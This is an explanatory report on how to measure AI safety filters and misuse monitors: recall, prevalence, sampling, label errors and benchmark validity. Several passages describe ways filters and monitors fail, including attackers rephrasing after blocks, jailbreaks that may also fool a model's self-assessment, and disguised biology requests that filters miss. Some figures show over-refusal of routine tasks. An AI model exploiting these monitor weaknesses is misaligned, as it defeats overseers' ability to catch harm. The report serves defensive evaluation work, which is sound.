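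- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or attack tasks the same method works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little work and skill it takes to turn the method into a real attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

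The scale separates serious failures from minor ones, which a percentage counts alike. A filter might block 99.9 percent of attempts and still have a CJS-4 weakness, while one that blocks 95 percent might let through only material that anyone could find with a search engine.

One objection is that every score rests on judgment. Capability gain depends on what else attackers could use at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it that month would have scored high, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it. The same answer would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Changing the score is reasonable, but assessors have to agree on what other tools can do, and this was also part of the dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5.

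Adding the axis scores together is a judgment too, because it lets a point for discoverability offset a point for capability gain. A devastating method known only to one trustworthy researcher gets a lower total than the same method after publication. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the total a poor measure of the filter's strength.

Assessors can disagree even about what counts as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks after about 74 hours of testing Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had only answered requests its policy allows. Four of the sessions ended in a working exploit. Anthropic attributes the critical steps to a source other than Fable 5.1, but another assessor might have counted four breaks.

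Anthropic reports in its September system card that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Jailbreaks up to CJS-3 on this scale could still exist, and Anthropic did the scoring itself. It calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. Independent assessors could test the scale by scoring the same jailbreaks without seeing each other's results. If their scores often differed by a level or more, a claim of "no critical jailbreaks" would depend heavily on who did the scoring.

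## The case for counting what got through

Red-teamers look for weaknesses that someone could exploit. People who measure content moderation on social media start from what users actually did and ask how much harm remained after moderation. An AI filter could block 99 percent of a test set, withstand weeks of expert attack and still perform badly by that standard, because real users may ask for things no tester thought of.

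Few people would dispute that the remaining harm is what matters to the public. That harm is hard to measure because a company has to count cases that its own systems did not detect.

### Proactive rate and prevalence

Social media companies have argued about this for years. Meta, which owns Facebook, reports a *proactive rate*, the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. For the third quarter of 2020, Facebook said it had acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech, with a proactive rate of about 95 percent. The denominator includes only content Facebook acted on, so the rate leaves out hateful posts that nobody found or reported. It therefore doesn't show that Facebook caught 95 percent of all hate speech.

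Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. The company's software finds 475, users report another 25, and the company removes all 500. Its proactive rate is 475 ÷ 500, or 95 percent, but it has removed only 5 percent of the hateful posts, and 9,500 are still up. If the company ignored the 25 user reports, its proactive rate would rise to 100 percent.

These invented numbers are close to Facebook's own. In internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen made public in 2021, Facebook staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. Facebook replied that removals were the wrong thing to count, partly because it also limits how many people see some posts, and that *prevalence* was a better measure.

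Prevalence is the share of content views that are of prohibited content. Meta estimates it by drawing a random sample of views and having reviewers judge what each user saw. For hate speech on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, the estimate was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000. In 2021, YouTube began publishing a similar measure, the *violative view rate*, which it estimated at 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 for the last quarter of 2020. The YouTube figure covers all its rules except those on spam, so it doesn't show that YouTube had more hate speech than Facebook. For some very rare violations, Meta has published only an upper limit because the sample contains too few cases for an estimate.

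The proactive rate of 95 percent, the removal rate of 3 to 5 percent and the prevalence of 0.1 percent could all be correct. A platform can miss most of its hate speech, and hate speech can still make up a small share of its billions of views.

Prevalence is the most useful of the three for learning what users encounter. It is a poor measure of a filter, though, because it also falls when fewer people post harmful material or when the company narrows its rules. Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, and posts it now permits no longer count as violations. Prevalence also gives every view the same weight, however severe the content.

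Other people can see and report a hateful post on a social network, but the only person who sees a chatbot's harmful answer is often the one who asked for it. AI companies therefore learn much less from user reports than social networks do, which makes harmful answers harder to measure. The closest thing to a prevalence figure for a chatbot is OpenAI's pre-release estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break the company's rules. That estimate leaves out any violations the automatic grader missed.

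### Looking for misses at random

In the example of a million conversations, reviewers who read every flagged one would find the 95 harmful ones that the filter caught. The harmful ones it missed are among the 994,905 unflagged conversations, which nobody has labelled. Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. It arises because doctors usually order a confirming test only for patients whose screening test was positive.

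The simplest solution is to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 and find nothing harmful. By the rule used earlier for tests with no successes, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of misses is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 300 harmful conversations among all those it left unflagged. It caught 95, so the reviewers can conclude only that its recall is at least 95 ÷ (95 + 300), or about 24 percent.

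| Harmful conversations found in 10,000 | Best estimate of misses | Best estimate of recall | Recall is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 24% |
| 1 | about 99 | 49% | 17% |
| 2 | about 199 | 32% | 13% |

The true number of misses in the example is 5, so the chance of finding at least one in the sample is about 5 percent. If the reviewers found one, their best estimate of recall would drop from 100 percent to 49 percent. A company that published its best estimate each month would usually report perfect recall and occasionally 49 percent or lower, even if the filter never changed.

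Reading more conversations helps slowly. To prove that recall is at least 90 percent, the reviewers would have to read about 237,000 unflagged conversations without finding a harmful one. At two minutes each, that would take one person nearly four years of full-time work. They would also probably find a harmful one, because with 5 misses in the pool, a sample that large has about a 74 percent chance of containing at least one.

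Random sampling works much better for common harms, such as harassment or sexual content, than for rare ones, such as requests for help with biological weapons. If 1 percent of unflagged conversations broke a rule, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value.

### Looking where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by concentrating on suspicious conversations. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the unflagged conversations into groups, called strata, and read a larger share of the groups where they expect more harm. The filter's own scores are a convenient way to divide them. If stratum *h* contains *Nₕ* conversations, and reviewers read *nₕ* of them at random and find *xₕ* harmful ones, then:

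estimated misses = the sum over all strata of *Nₕ* × *xₕ* ÷ *nₕ*

Suppose that 4 of the filter's 5 misses are among the 10,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. The reviewers read 5,000 of those 10,000 and 5,000 of the rest.

| Stratum | Conversations | Read | Typical finds | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything else | 984,905 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

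The estimate is 4 misses, for a recall of 96 percent, which is close to the true figure. The reviewers have also read two harmful conversations that the company can act on and use to improve the filter. A purely random sample of the same size would probably have contained no harmful conversations.

However, the guarantee is weaker. Finding nothing in 5,000 of the low-scoring conversations still allows for about 590 misses among them, compared with 300 for the purely random sample. Finding even one harmful conversation there would also change the estimate a lot, because each conversation reviewed in that group stands for about 197 others. The method is precise only if the filter gives nearly all harmful conversations fairly high scores, which the reviewers can't establish from a small sample.

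The assumption is also risky when someone is trying to beat the filter. A good jailbreak makes a harmful request look ordinary, so it gets a low score and ends up in the group that reviewers barely read. To reduce this risk, a company can define the strata by other information, such as an account's history or the score from an unrelated classifier.

### Estimating from two detectors

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked. If half the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. The same calculation works for a filter and a separate monitor that examine the same conversations.

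Suppose the monitor finds 60 harmful conversations, and the filter has flagged 57 of them.

| | Monitor flagged | Monitor missed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged | 57 | 38 |
| Filter missed | 3 | unknown |

The filter flagged 57 of the monitor's 60 finds, so its estimated recall is 95 percent. The estimated total is:

harmful conversations ≈ filter's catches × monitor's catches ÷ catches in common = 95 × 60 ÷ 57 = 100

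The two systems together found 98, so about 2 escaped both. Allowing only for sampling error, the filter's recall is between about 86 and 98 percent, a far narrower range than 10,000 random conversations could give. Reviewers only have to check the conversations that at least one system flagged.

The estimate assumes independence, meaning that the filter is as likely to catch a harmful conversation the monitor missed as one the monitor caught. Real detectors usually violate this assumption because they tend to catch the same blatant cases and miss the same disguised ones. If there were another 100 harmful conversations that used a disguise neither system recognizes, the four cells of the table would look the same and the estimate would still be 95 percent, but the filter's true recall would be 95 ÷ 200, or 47.5 percent.

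Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the filter specialized in weapons and the monitor in fraud, they would catch few of the same outputs, and the formula would greatly overstate how much harm there was. With three or more detectors, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence from the pattern of overlaps, but adding detectors doesn't reveal harm that all of them always miss.

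With a single detector, a company can also estimate the total number of harmful outputs by dividing the detector's confirmed catches by its recall on a test set. The filter in the example caught 95, so a test recall of 95 percent would imply a total of 100. This assumes the filter performs as well on live traffic as on the test, which is usually what is in doubt.

### Anthropic's self-assessment monitor

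A company with a capable model can have it read far more conversations than people could. In October, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a monitor that Anthropic uses to do this. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the assessment takes little extra computation. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at under 2 percent and reports that users never see the exchange.

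On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The stronger classifier is a model that follows written instructions to judge conversations. The 78 and 94 percent figures therefore exclude any harm that this classifier missed.

Suppose the stronger classifier finds 80 percent of truly harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. Self-assessment catches 78 percent of the conversations the classifier finds, or about 62 percent of all harmful conversations. Nobody knows how many it catches of the 20 percent the classifier misses, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62 percent, if it catches none of them, to 82 percent, if it catches them all. In general, when the stronger classifier has recall *r*, the true recall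 of self-assessment lies between 0.78 × *r* and 0.78 × *r* + (1 − *r*).

| Stronger classifier's recall | Lowest true recall | Highest true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 79% |
| 80% | 62% | 82% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |

The lower end of each range is more plausible than the upper end, because conversations that fool a stronger classifier will often fool a weaker one. Claude's training makes shared mistakes even more likely. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic taught Claude to write its assessments using examples from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and later rewarded it for giving similar priority scores. If Mythos Preview or a closely related model also served as the stronger classifier, the 78 percent would partly measure how well Claude imitates the model it learned from.

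Still, Zhang and colleagues say that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. Comparing self-assessment with a stronger classifier can't measure this benefit, because a harmful conversation that self-assessment flags and the classifier passes is counted as a false positive.

In one investigation that 凤凰网 describes, the monitor found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer using Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic sent the evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the US. One customer like this can account for most of the harm a monitor misses. Before the discovery, those violations were all misses, so a monitor that caught every other harmful conversation in the same period might still have had low recall, even though it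 missed only one customer.

The article also reports that recall rises steeply with model size, from about 16 percent for the smallest of four models to 96 percent for the largest, at the same false-positive rate of 1 percent. Since 96 percent is well above the 78 percent for Fable 5, the two tests presumably used different conversations or labels. In another experiment, the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category barely fell, and stayed at 80 to 90 percent or more for fraud. That is encouraging for detecting unknown kinds of misuse, although the model's earlier training had already included text about both fraud and cyberattacks.

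A false-positive rate of 1 percent is high for a monitor that examines everything. If 100 in a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would catch 78 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. According to the article, Anthropic's system deals with this by grouping the flags by organization each night and sending accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

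Grouping flags by account can help a great deal. Suppose a harmless account has 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag. About 18 percent of such accounts would get at least one flag, but only about one in 1,000 would get three or more. Someone who had 20 harmful conversations that day would almost certainly get three or more. The benefit shrinks if false flags cluster, as they would for a virologist whose every question looks suspicious. The method can also miss someone who needs only one answer.

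O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the model is checking its own work. A small separate classifier understands less, but it never took part in the conversation. A jailbreak that persuades Claude to give a harmful answer may also persuade it that the answer was harmless. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and outside controls that the model can't override. The objection also applies to estimates of misses based on the overlap between self-assessment and Claude's refusals, because the same model makes both judgments.

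One result in the Chinese article suggests that self-assessment does perform poorly against deliberate attack. Using it to block answers in real time reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent, so it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. According to the article, attackers learn from a block what to change, then rephrase and try again. Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background, where attackers get no such feedback. Its recall there may be higher, but the harmful answer has already reached the user by the time anyone sees the flag.

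### OpenAI's image classifier

Companies that look for child sexual abuse material face the same problem of counting misses. They can recognize known images by their digital fingerprints, but new images, including AI-generated ones, have no fingerprint on file. In November 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier for such images, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that explains how a model works and how well it performs. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the release. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the model card the first for a classifier of this kind.

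Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that images the new classifier flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

The doubling of precision follows from the 48 percent drop in flags. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, its precision was 10 percent. The new one would flag 520 and find the same 100, for a precision of 19 percent. Whenever the number of flags falls by 48 percent and the catches stay the same, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.92.

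This is an improvement for the people who have to look at the images, but it doesn't show how many abusive images each tool missed. If each missed 25, its recall was 80 percent, and if each missed 900, its recall was 10 percent. The number of abusive images that both tools caught would help estimate the total. If each found 100 and 80 were the same images, the two-detector formula would suggest a total of 125. The true total would probably be higher, since two classifiers from one company are likely to miss some of the same images.

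The comparison also used images uploaded to ChatGPT. Results may differ on other services, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Three companies that tried the classifier early reported percentages, each with a different denominator.

| Company | Result | Denominator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% as new abuse material | The classifier's high-confidence flags | Precision at a strict threshold |
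| invideo AI | One in four led to a ban | Flagged cases | Precision combined with the company's rules on bans |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% | Cases of drawings or animations that sexualize children | Recall for one type of material |

The figures don't show that the classifier works best at SafetyKit and worst at invideo AI, or support any other ranking, because the same classifier at the same setting could produce all three. The fal figure covers only the classifier's highest-confidence flags, and some flagged users at invideo AI may have broken a rule without being banned. Only SafetyKit's figure concerns misses, and its denominator can include only cases that someone had already identified.

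*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out a difference between racial groups that overall recall would hide. On OpenAI's test set, the classifier's main signal caught 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups in the model card. The share it missed was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high for images tagged as Black as for the other groups.

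If live traffic resembles the test set, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children, and that abuse would look less common than it is. Suppose users upload 100 images of Black victims and 100 of victims from the group with 90.3 percent recall. The classifier would find about 61 of the first and 90 of the second. An analyst who counted only those would conclude that about 40 percent of the victims were Black, when the true share is 50 percent.

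Rodriguez and colleagues state the same condition explicitly, and note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They add that other developers publish no comparable cards, so nobody can tell whether those developers' classifiers do better. OpenAI's openness may make its product look worse than a competitor's product with the same fault.

The card identifies other weaknesses. According to ROOST, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

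Better detection can make the problem seem to grow. As ROOST notes, the totals that NCMEC and other hotlines publish reflect how much companies detect and report, not the true volume of abuse. If the amount of abuse material stayed the same and companies' recall rose from 30 to 60 percent, reports would double. A company that judged its filters by the number of reports could not tell whether detection had improved or abuse had doubled.

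### Traffic that no filter examined

All of these methods assume that the company can sample from all of its traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, described a case in which the company could not (summarized in Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback for training. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

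The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging, so no flags from these exchanges reached any reviewer. A company that sampled unflagged conversations from its usual logs would never have drawn any of these exchanges, so its estimates of recall and prevalence would have been the same with or without the gap.

Anthropic's tests of the classifiers during those months may have been entirely accurate for the traffic they covered. Total recall also depends on how much of the harm passes through that traffic:

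share of all harm caught = recall on examined traffic × share of harm that is in examined traffic

Suppose a filter examines 99 percent of traffic and catches 95 percent of the harm in what it examines. If harm is spread evenly, the filter catches 94 percent of all harm. If a fifth of the harm is in the unexamined 1 percent, it catches only 76 percent. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to look for the unexamined part, and the contractor platforms were not hard to enter. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and according to the report, many of those vendors had no screening that could stop people who posed this kind of threat. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

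Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62 from other sources.

Sonnet 5 recognized 62 high-risk transcripts from outside Anthropic's teams and the red-teaming exercises. That is a small number beside 133 million exchanges, and it is good evidence against widespread, obvious misuse. But Sonnet 5's recall on this traffic is as hard to establish as any other filter's. If it caught half of such transcripts, about another 62 are still unidentified. Anthropic can search again with a better classifier for as long as it keeps the transcripts.

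## Whether test items and labels stand for live use

Each of the four approaches measures a safety system on one group of cases and uses the result to predict how it will perform on another. A filter that catches 95 percent of test prompts may catch a much smaller share of the harmful requests that real users send. The test items may differ from those requests, some labels may be wrong or follow a different policy, or the system may have changed since the test. A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't solve any of these problems.

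### How items get into a test

Developers of test sets write items, generate them with a model, or collect them from past attacks and past flags.

| Source of harmful items | Usual effect on measured recall | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write them | Up or down | Plain requests are easy to catch, and expertly disguised ones are hard |
| A model generates them | Up | A similar model may have written the filter's training data |
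| Published attacks | Up | The filter may have trained on them |
| Cases an older filter flagged | Up | Filters tend to catch the same obvious cases |
| Cases a filter missed | Down | Only hard cases remain |

Experts who write test prompts usually try to cover every topic, whether or not people often ask about it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts that 15 specialists wrote by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks. The four most cautious models refused 94 to 96 percent of these, but answered up to 83 percent of the prompts on one theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety. Someone who asked only about that theme would usually get an answer, but the theme is such a small part of the benchmark that it barely lowers the overall score.

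If a test reports recall for each type of request, a reader can adjust the total to a different mix:

expected recall = the sum over all types of (share of live harmful requests × recall on that type)

A filter that catches 99 percent of plain harmful requests and 60 percent of disguised ones scores 79.5 percent on a test with equal numbers of each. In live use, it would catch about 97 percent of harmful requests if 95 percent of them were plain, and about 62 percent if 95 percent were disguised. Reweighting the test results to match live use can't account for types of request that the test leaves out.

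Published attacks have a different weakness, which is that filter developers often train on them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that one filter's training data overlapped with a public set of attacks. The filter caught 99.6 percent of the attacks in the affected category, which made up about a tenth of the set. Without that category, its overall recall fell from 80.6 to 78.4 percent, though some of the drop may be because those attacks were easier anyway. Young (2025) tested ten open filters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and all ten did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, although the two groups had different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts.

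The choice of harmless items affects the false-positive rate. For the benchmark *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took unsafe prompts from an existing set of attacks and safe ones from WildChat conversations that the dataset's creators had labelled safe. This selection leaves out harmless prompts that the creators mislabelled as harmful. Such prompts are among the most likely to cause false alarms, so filters probably have lower false-positive rates on TRACE than they would on all harmless WildChat prompts.

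### Cases that an older filter flagged

Previously flagged conversations are convenient test cases because reviewers have already read and labelled them. Suppose there were 100 harmful conversations last month, and the old filter flagged 80 of them. A new filter catches 76 of those 80, plus 4 of the 20 that the old one missed. It would score 95% on a test made up of the flagged conversations, although it catches only 80% of all the harmful ones.

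| Test cases | Number | Caught by the new filter | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful conversations | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Those the old filter flagged | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Those the old filter missed | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The new filter catches exactly as many harmful conversations as the old one, but a company that tested it on past flags would report 95 percent. If the old filter had recall *r*, and the new one catches a share *a* of the cases the old one flagged and a share *b* of those it missed, then:

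new filter's recall = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

The company can measure only *a* from past flags. If *a* is 95 percent and *r* is 80 percent, the new filter's true recall could be anywhere from 76 to 96 percent. The company usually doesn't know *r*, so it can't calculate even that range.

If a filter is tested only on its past failures, its recall starts at zero, so the next version will almost certainly show an improvement. Some of that improvement may be luck. If a filter's verdicts vary between runs and it catches certain prompts half the time, recall on the ones it missed in one run will rise from 0 to 50 percent when the developer runs the same filter again.

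### Disguised biology tasks

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a 2026 test with deliberately difficult items. The company tested six publicly downloadable filters on 73 tasks from *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a benchmark by Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026). The 40 routine tasks came from published research. The 33 red-team tasks looked like ordinary laboratory work but concealed a hazard, often in an attached file. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only its sequence shows that it is a toxin. LatchBio pasted the files into the prompts, ran each filter three times on each task and took the majority verdict.

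| Filter | Threats caught | Routine tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its most aggressive threshold | 24% | Over 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 had the highest recall but also blocked 22 of the 40 routine tasks. With so few tasks, a filter that flagged threats and routine tasks at the same rate would show a gap this large between the two rates about one time in 15. Shieldstral, a new filter from the French company Mistral, did worse than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.41. It usually gave a randomly chosen routine task a higher danger score than a randomly chosen threat, so changing its threshold could not help.

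LatchBio cautions that the tasks are unlike what some of these filters were trained on. Only Llama Guard 4's list of harms explicitly includes biological weapons. The company argues that filters should handle such tasks anyway, because biological weapons are a central concern for AI developers. The results are a good reason not to rely on these filters to catch disguised biological threats, but they don't show how often the filters would catch someone who asks for a weapon in plain words. The test is harder for a filter that reacts to vocabulary, because the benchmark's specialists wrote the threats to avoid obvious warning terms, and many routine tasks contain words such as "toxin" or "pathogen".

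Even the 76 percent may not carry over to other disguised threats. Llama Guard 4's weapons category fired 34 times on routine research and only 3 times on threats. The filter caught threats mainly under "Code Interpreter Abuse", and LatchBio suspects it was reacting to the scripts and sequence files in the prompts. It might miss a threat that came without those files.

Filters can also miss harmful prompts on specialized subjects, even when the harm isn't hidden in a data file. *ExpGuard* (2026) compared filters on professional topics at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The older Llama Guard 3 caught 48 percent of harmful finance prompts, 37 percent of legal ones and 21 percent of medical ones.

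### Local language

Llama Guard 3 also performed poorly on prompts from Taiwan. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested it on 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts. It caught 56.4 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of the harmless ones. After further training on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts, it caught 94.0 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt.

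About 69 percent of the original misses used a format from Taiwanese internet forums in which an insult or harmful request is phrased as an idle, gossipy question. Others used local slang or mixed Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. Mandarin is not one of Llama Guard 3's officially supported languages, so a buyer in Taiwan would have had some warning. But Chu and colleagues point out that even official support for a language may not cover how people in a particular place use it.

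The size of the improvement is less certain. Chu and colleagues started with about 100,000 forum posts and chatbot prompts, and used scores from two existing moderation tools to choose 2,939 for people to label. The harmless examples came from those with low scores. If both tools missed a harmful prompt, it could have ended up labelled as harmless, and a filter that correctly flagged it would have been marked as making a false positive. The measured recall of every filter in the study may therefore be too high.

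The selection may also have favored the retrained filter. An uncensored model produced nearly half of the harmful examples in the whole collection by rewriting harmless prompts. The training and test prompts both came from this collection, so the filter was retrained on prompts similar to those in the test. Its F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.965 on the Taiwanese test, but only from 0.538 to 0.645 on ToxicChat, a separate set of real user prompts.

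### Labels under different policies

In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which trained on far more Mandarin text, raised 21 false alarms at its strict setting, 18 of them on political topics. One prompt asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Annotators in Taiwan considered the request ordinary civic discussion, but a company elsewhere might want to block it. If that company relabelled all 18 prompts as harmful, Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate would fall from 3.9 to 0.6 percent without any change to the filter.

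Requests with both good and bad uses raise the same difficulty. Marshall and colleagues divide the prompts that models should refuse for the general public into two groups. Models should refuse 249 of them for everyone, except perhaps a few specially vetted biosecurity experts, but should answer the other 149 for verified researchers, so the correct label for those 149 depends on who is asking. A filter built for a service that admits only verified researchers could follow this policy perfectly by blocking the 249 and allowing the 149. Its recall would be 63 percent under the labels for the general public, which count all 398 prompts as ones to block.

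Wintermute and colleagues write that a test of biosecurity refusals "has no single correct answer". Across 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates on the test's routine tasks ranged from 7 to 74 percent. Nearly every pairing refused routine tasks more often than red-team ones. Missing a concealed hazard is a failure under almost any policy, but refusing a routine task may be a mistake or a deliberate margin like the one on Fable 5.

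Policies also differ in whether they define harm by the words used or the purpose behind them. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) asked models to judge the same content under different written rules. Under one rule, content is unsafe if violent, sexual or other sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Another rule depends only on whether the content expresses or implies a harmful intention. A graphic passage from a history of a massacre would probably be unsafe under the first rule and safe under the second. A filter that follows one rule accurately will appear to make mistakes on a test that uses the other.

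*Safety-Flag* (2026) converts seven safety benchmarks into a single task, in which a model either flags each item or does not. The common format makes scores easier to compare but can't settle disagreements about what should count as harmful.

### What a few wrong labels do

If 50 of 1,000 test items labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect filter flags the other 950 and scores 95 percent. A filter that scores 99 percent must have flagged at least 40 of the harmless ones. Above 95 percent, a higher score on this test means the filter shares more of the labellers' mistakes.

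Label errors do much more damage in live traffic. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a model provides the reference labels for the full million. It labels all 100 harmful conversations correctly, but also mislabels 0.1 percent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000, as harmful. About 1,100 conversations are then labelled harmful. A perfect filter flags only the 100 that really are, so its recall appears to be 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9 percent.

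| Harmless conversations the grader mislabels | Number mislabelled | Apparent recall of a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

When recall is measured against a grader's labels, a perfect filter's apparent recall equals the grader's precision. A worse filter can score higher if it makes the same mistakes as the grader. If the grader labels 1,100 conversations harmful but only 100 of them are, a perfect filter would have an apparent recall of about 9 percent. A filter that flags those 100 and half of the 1,000 mislabelled ones would have an apparent recall of 600 ÷ 1,100, or about 55 percent.

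On a test set of 1,000 harmless items, the same grader would wrongly label about one as harmful. A developer could test it carefully, find it almost perfect and then get useless figures from live traffic. People can correct the false labels by rereading the 1,100 conversations, which takes about 37 hours at two minutes each, but this doesn't reveal any harm that the grader missed. Using a stronger classifier to measure Anthropic's self-assessment monitor had the same problem.

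### How often graders and people agree

Researchers often summarize agreement with *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Several recent studies used kappa to check model graders against people. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a Claude model with one human annotator on answers to harmful requests. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five models with that of three people, on answers from models that process sound and images. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) concerns undesirable behavior by chatbots, *Chain of Risk* (2026) covers models' written reasoning as well as their answers, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) examines mental-health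 counseling.

| Study | Sample | Model–human agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | 185 responses | 0.86 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | 500 responses | 0.78 |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 samples | 0.71 for reasoning, 0.74 for answers |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 180 comparisons | 0.71 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 dialogues | 0.33 to 0.39 |

Human annotators also sometimes disagree with one another. Kappa between them was 0.84 in *Omni-SafetyBench* and 0.76 in *EUDAIMONIA*, only slightly higher than between models and people. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from ambiguous cases rather than poor grading.

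*MHSafeEval* has the lowest kappa even though the model agreed with the experts on 78 to 87 percent of the dialogues. High agreement means less when most of a sample is harmful. If two graders each call 85 percent of the dialogues harmful, they will agree on about 74.5 percent of them by chance, so 83 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33.

None of these samples is large enough to show that a grader mislabels fewer than one harmless conversation in a thousand. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the model and the annotators disagreed in about 13 percent of comparisons. Ordinary conversations are easier to judge than the study's responses, but even if the grader wrongly labelled only 0.13 percent of them harmful, a perfect filter's measured recall in the million-conversation example would be about 7 percent.

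*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much less accurate grading. Its researchers attacked four open models with five methods and collected human labels for 6,642 of the responses. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four established graders were right only slightly more than half the time.

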